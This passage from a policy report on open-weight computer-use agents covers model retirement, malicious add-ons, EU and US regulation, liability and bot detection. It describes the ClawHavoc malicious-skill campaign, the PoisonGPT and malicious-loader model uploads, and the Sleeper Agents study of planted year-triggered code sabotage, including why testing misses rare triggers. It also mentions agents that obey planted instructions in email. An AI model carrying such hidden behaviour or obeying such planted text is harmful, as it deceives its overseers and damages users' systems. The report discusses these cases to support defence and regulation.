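Providers can retire hosted models quickly. Google's older computer-use model has October 2025 in its name, and Google's published schedule listed its shutdown for 28 July 2026, about nine months later, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the replacement. A customer that had spent months testing the old model on its claims system would have had to start again. Providers can change the filters around a model much faster, as OpenAI did when it improved Operator's monitor in a day. That change was good for security, but such changes can also break a task that worked the day before.

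Prices also change. Zhou and colleagues estimated that Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 66 cents a task on four real tasks on a Mac, and its price doubles on 1 January 2027. If updating a claim cost the same, the bill for 100,000 claims a year would rise from about $66,000 to $132,000, though those tasks were probably longer than a claim update. The extra $66,000 would buy a good deal of hardware but probably wouldn't cover a full-time engineer to maintain it.

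Downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them. This is an advantage for a regulated firm, because the model it tested in March is the model it runs in December. But a flaw found in April also remains unless someone acts. The insurer would have to follow the news about its model, install or train a corrected version, and test it again on its own claims. It should also repeat the test after changing the harness.

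Some of the open software is also unfinished. OpenDuet has no deployment guide or ready-made package, so a firm has to download the code and follow the quick-start instructions. The free terms for the service behind CopilotKit cover only development, testing and demonstrations, so an office would have to pay to use it for real work.

Most insurers without a strong technical team will find a hosted agent easier to keep safe, because the provider patches the model, watches for attacks and runs the hardware. Self-hosting makes more sense when the firm will pay people to maintain the agent, and either the data is very sensitive or a changed model would mean months of retesting.

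### Malicious add-ons

A firm that assembles its own agent also has to trust everyone who supplied a part. Many agents accept add-ons, often called skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. One of the best-known collections is ClawHub, which offers skills for OpenClaw, an open framework for agents that people control through messaging apps.

In February 2026, Koi Security published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It judged 341 of them malicious, or about 12%, and traced 335 to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as useful tools, such as trackers for cryptocurrency wallets. Their instructions began with installing another program, which on a Mac was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and other private data.

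The attack targeted the person installing the skill, so a more careful model would not necessarily have prevented it. It also did not depend on open weights, since OpenClaw can call closed models such as Claude, and users who did so faced the same danger.

A bad add-on is especially harmful if it can control the desktop. There is no reason to think the add-on *Open Computer Use* is malicious, but it shows how much access such tools need. Users install it from ClawHub with one command. On a Mac, they must then grant it permission to record the screen and control other applications, a step that Windows and Linux do not require. Its listing shows an audit result of "Pass", which is some reassurance, but an office would still want to pin the version it had checked.

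Rabbit makes installation even easier, as users paste a skill's web address into the chat and OS3 sets it up. Pogorelec observes that this removes a step when users might have read what they were adding. Whichever model it uses, an insurer could reasonably forbid staff to add skills themselves and keep a short list of approved ones.

### Counterfeit models and planted behaviour

The weights themselves can also be dangerous. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with *PoisonGPT*, a version of the open model GPT-J altered to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model otherwise behaved almost normally, so a downloader who tried a few ordinary questions would have noticed nothing. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

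Other uploads attack the computer directly. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code when loaded. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. Some older file formats allow this because they can contain code as well as the model's weights. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights, which prevents this attack but not the kind Mithril demonstrated.

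An insurer can protect itself from counterfeits by downloading from the developer's account and comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. This matters most for compressed copies, which third parties often make to fit a large model on a small machine. H Company publishes its own compressed versions of the largest Holo3.1 model, so its users have less reason to download a third party's copy. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody altered the file after the developer released it, but the original could still contain something malicious.

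In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether standard safety training could remove hidden behaviour from models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived the safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

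Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *q* of tasks, the chance that *n* random test tasks all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. The insurer would probably pass the model as safe and then, at 400 claims a day, encounter the trigger after about 25 working days on average.

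A defender who has the weights can also examine a model's internal activity. In a follow-up experiment, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used this activity to predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. Only the provider can run this test on a closed service. The researchers cautioned that the behaviour, which they had planted themselves, might be easier to detect than deception that arose in some other way.

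These experiments on chat and coding models show that planted behaviour is possible, but they do not suggest that any popular computer-use agent contains it. An employee or poisoned training data could plant the same behaviour in a closed model, so customers have to trust the developer's internal security. Customers who download open weights also have to be sure who supplied their copy.

### What companies have decided

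Many American companies have judged the risks of foreign open models acceptable. A study by the Republican chairs of two House committees, reported by The Record in November 2026, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese open-weight models. Low cost, easy customisation and good results attracted companies to the models. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. Their examples concern AI models in general, so they give little indication of how many firms let such a model operate a desktop.

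A firm that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send any data to China. Its main risks are planted behaviour, careless training and the loss of future updates. A firm that uses the same model through the developer's online service also sends its data to China, so a single policy for both will be too strict for self-hosting or too lax for the online service.

Open agents have met more resistance than open models. Paresh Dave of *Wired* reported in February 2026 that several technology companies had restricted OpenClaw. A Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their normal work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Valere, a software company, banned it, then let its research team try it on an old computer to look for flaws and ways to fix them. The trial seems wiser than a plain ban because it gave the firm a chance to learn what a safe version would need. These companies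 were worried about a harness with wide access to people's files and accounts, and putting a closed model inside it would not have removed that worry.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered a broader rule in October, saying that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). The advice suits Microsoft's business, which includes security software and GitHub, but it is sound for both open and closed models. Firms already know how to limit insiders, and the insurer would do the same here by giving the agent its own login, letting it enter the £2,300 and leaving the approval to the claims handler.

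## What regulators can reach

An insurer can give its agent a separate login because it knows the agent exists and controls the machine the agent runs on. A regulator usually doesn't know which agents are running or where, so it has to place duties on someone it can find: the model's developer, a company that hosts the model, the business or person who uses it, or the operator of a website where the agent works. Publishing the weights greatly weakens a regulator's power over the developer but barely changes what the regulator can require of a business such as a bank.

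### Developers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Open-source developers can skip the documentation if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, publish its weights, and describe its architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a research-only licence doesn't qualify, so the contradictory terms on OpenCUA-72B's download page could have legal consequences.

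These basic duties have little to do with safety. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and open-source developers are not exempt from them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

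The Commission has been able to enforce all this since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have the model taken off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, delayed some other rules but did not change this start date.

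The office is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

A duty to test a model before release works equally well for open and closed models. An order to fix a flaw after release is much less effective for open-weight models, because the developer can't change the copies people already have.

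Foreign developers are even harder to reach. The Act covers them if they offer models in the EU, and it normally requires them to appoint a representative there. But open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model has systemic risk, so a small laboratory in Hong Kong may have nobody in Europe whom the Commission can contact.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That list includes neither Thinking Machines nor any Chinese developer. An auditor could examine an open-weight model before publication but couldn't monitor the copies afterwards.

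China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer such services. Alibaba presumably has to follow the rules if it runs a Qwen agent for Chinese customers, but someone who downloads the weights in Manchester doesn't. The Chinese government has mostly encouraged open release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", though the government has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

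### A capable agent below the threshold

A standard estimate of the work that goes into training a model is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model needs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 billion active parameters, the number in Holo3-35B-A3B, on an assumed 20 trillion tokens:

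6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³.

That is about one twenty-eighth of the EU's threshold. The developer would need to train on roughly 556 trillion tokens to cross it. The formula leaves out some work, such as letting an agent practise tasks by trial and error, but the true total would have to be about 28 times the estimate to reach the threshold. The model would still count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for that at about 10²³ operations. However, a developer that published the weights under a suitable licence would have to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary.

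Training compute is also a poor guide to desktop skill. Assuming the same 20 trillion tokens, OpenCUA-72B would have taken 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 24 times as many as Holo3 but still below the threshold. Yet Holo3 scored 35 points higher on OSWorld-Verified.

The threshold is defensible because lawmakers meant it to catch the most powerful general models, and a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. A model of Holo3's size is unlikely to match the best closed models at finding new flaws in web browsers. But a small agent that is good at filling in forms may be enough to open fake accounts.

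The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering its abilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Nobody has to register to run a downloaded model, so the Commission would struggle to count its users.

A threshold based on test scores would fit desktop agents better, but it would be harder to apply. A better harness can more than double a model's score, so a regulator would have to specify the harness and retest as harnesses improved. By then, the weights might already be public.

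### Hosts

Many people who use an open-weight model pay a company to run it on its servers rather than downloading it themselves. That host can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, as OpenAI can for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could require hosts to do these things for any model they serve, whoever developed it.

This would work best for very large models such as Kimi K3, which most users can run only on someone else's servers. A compressed Holo3.1 runs on a good desktop computer. The small agents that fall below the compute threshold are therefore also the easiest to run without a host.

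An attack on South Korean banks this autumn shows how a company that hosts a model might help stop or investigate misuse. The FBI's alert on the thefts didn't identify the model, but the House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed the account and might hold records for investigators if the attacker used its own online service, but not if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

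Regulators could also set rules for websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face. These sites can delete a listing, but that has little effect once people have copied the weights. The committee warns that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. A site might recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint.

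### Who pays for damage

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that lawmakers corrected in May. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Software counts as a product under the law, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud.

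EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of them had published draft laws, so the new rules may start late in some countries.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A researcher who posts an agent online as a hobby is clearly exempt. H Company has a weaker claim to the exemption because the directive covers commercial supply even when it is free of charge, and a court could decide that the free Holo3.1 weights promote the company's paid business. A court might also have to decide whether a bare file of weights is software. According to the directive's introductory notes, information, including mere source code, is not a product.

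A business that builds someone's free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, and the unpaid developer is not. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others also counts as its manufacturer. A firm that retrains an open-weight agent and sells the result could therefore be liable for harm caused by its changes.

The directive does not cover many of the mistakes a desktop agent is likely to make. Assuming a court finds the agent defective, some of this report's examples would be decided as follows.

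| What the agent does | Would the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Books a hot tub for a pregnant guest, who is injured | Yes, because it covers personal injury |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, because it covers the loss of private data |
| Deletes an insurer's claims records | No, because they are professional data |
| Pays £1,840 to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
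| Sends a patient's record to a stranger | No, but data-protection law may apply |

Under the directive, if an agent is defective because it obeys planted instructions too easily, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming the attacker. A standard open-source licence such as MIT disclaims all liability, but the directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid paying an injured person. Warnings on a model card aren't enough to make a defective product safe.

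Open weights make it less clear who must provide updates. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update as long as the product is within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. OpenAI can update its hosted agents at any time, while H Company can publish a better version of Holo3.1 but can't install it on anyone's computer. Courts will have to decide whether that amounts to control.

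The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for connected products, including software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act has a similar exemption for non-commercial open-source software, as heise's *EU directive* notes. The Act suits harnesses better than models, because a bug that lets an email run commands is a vulnerability a programmer can fix, whereas a model that obeys one malicious email in twenty may have no single bug to report or repair.

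| Date | What begins in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products that reach the market from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
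| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

### Companies that deploy agents

A company that uses an agent is much easier to regulate than an anonymous downloader. It has an address and accounts, and often a licence it could lose. Its duties also depend mainly on what the agent does, whether or not the weights are public.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027, will cover uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. A company that uses an AI system for these purposes will have to have competent people oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The open-source exemptions don't remove these duties. An agent that processes insurance claims for burst pipes would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act's insurance category covers only life and health policies.

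Open weights can shift the practical work of compliance onto the company that uses the agent. A company that buys a finished high-risk product can expect the supplier to provide instructions and safety documents. But if it builds its own recruitment agent from downloaded weights, it may count as the supplier and would then have to produce these itself.

Regulators also need to know that an agent is in use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and it grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

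### Limits based on origin

American proposals often treat a model's origin as the problem. The House chairmen's report of 20 November 2026 on the use of Chinese open-weight models followed a seven-month investigation. The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The chairmen don't oppose open weights as such. The investigation also examined whether American policy leaves companies choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

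Several proposals in Congress target Chinese AI. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries unless they get special approval, MeriTalk reports. A draft described in Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

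The table separates these limits from ones that depend on openness or training compute.

| Rule or proposal | What it depends on | Could it cover an American open-weight model? | Could it cover a closed Chinese model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption from documentation | Openness | Yes | No |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Usually training compute | Yes | Yes |
| US ban on open-source models, reportedly considered in July | Openness | Yes | No |
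| No Adversarial AI Act | Origin | No | Yes |
| Draft sanctions for copying | Origin and conduct | No | Yes |

A model's origin is hard to define when developers build on each other's weights. H Company, a French firm, built Holo3.1 on Alibaba's Qwen models. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot AI's Kimi. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training Inkling. A ban on only the original Chinese files would be easy to avoid, but extending it to every descendant would also ban many Western products.

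Restrictions on a model's country of origin can protect a government agency from behaviour planted in the model or from depending on a foreign supplier. They do much less to prevent misuse, because federal contracting rules don't affect fraudsters, who can download Qwen-CUA whatever Congress decides.

### Users

Ordinary criminal law applies to someone who commits fraud with an agent, whether or not the agent's weights are public. Public weights make the person harder to find, because no provider has an account for them or a record of their requests. The AI Act adds little here, since its duties for users don't cover private, non-professional activity.

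An American court has considered who is responsible when an agent visits a website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a temporary order against Perplexity, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August.

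The deciding question in the case was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

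The ruling depends on where the browser runs, not on whether the weights are public. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a company whose own servers contact the website directly, or that controls its agent more closely, could still be liable. By contrast, when someone runs Holo3.1 at home, no AI company takes part in the agent's visit to the website.

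The court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users, and it didn't rule out other claims against Perplexity. But suing customers one by one is slow and unpopular, and proving what happened may be difficult. HaystackID notes that the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider. If the model runs locally, there are no provider records.

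### Websites

To recognise or deter automated visitors, websites can publish a file asking software to stay away, block addresses that belong to data centres, set puzzles, or look for unusually fast typing and straight pointer movements. In a newer method, the agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature.

Signatures identify only agents whose operators want to be identified. People's browsers don't sign requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person or an agent. CAISI began work on standards for agents in early 2026, including how they identify themselves, but a voluntary standard will also miss agents whose operators don't want them identified.

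A local agent in the user's browser is especially hard to detect. It uses the user's internet address, cookies and login, and the website receives ordinary clicks and page requests. The screenshots and the model's reasoning never reach the site. The agent's behaviour may still reveal it, but anyone who controls the harness can disguise this by adding pauses and irregular pointer movements.

Even a good detector would annoy many customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop gets a million visits a day and agents make 1% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, so about 69% of the visitors it flagged would be human. If agents made 10% of visits, that share would fall to about 17%.

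Regulators can instead require websites to protect risky actions, whether a person or an agent is clicking. EU payment rules already make banks confirm most online payments with two independent checks and tie the confirmation to the amount and the payee. In the invoice example, the office manager would see the £1,840 and the supplier's name before approving, even if the agent's harness didn't require it to ask first. This would work the same way for GPT-6 Astra and OpenCUA. It would fail if the agent could read the code from the manager's phone, so the second check has to stay on a device the agent can't operate.
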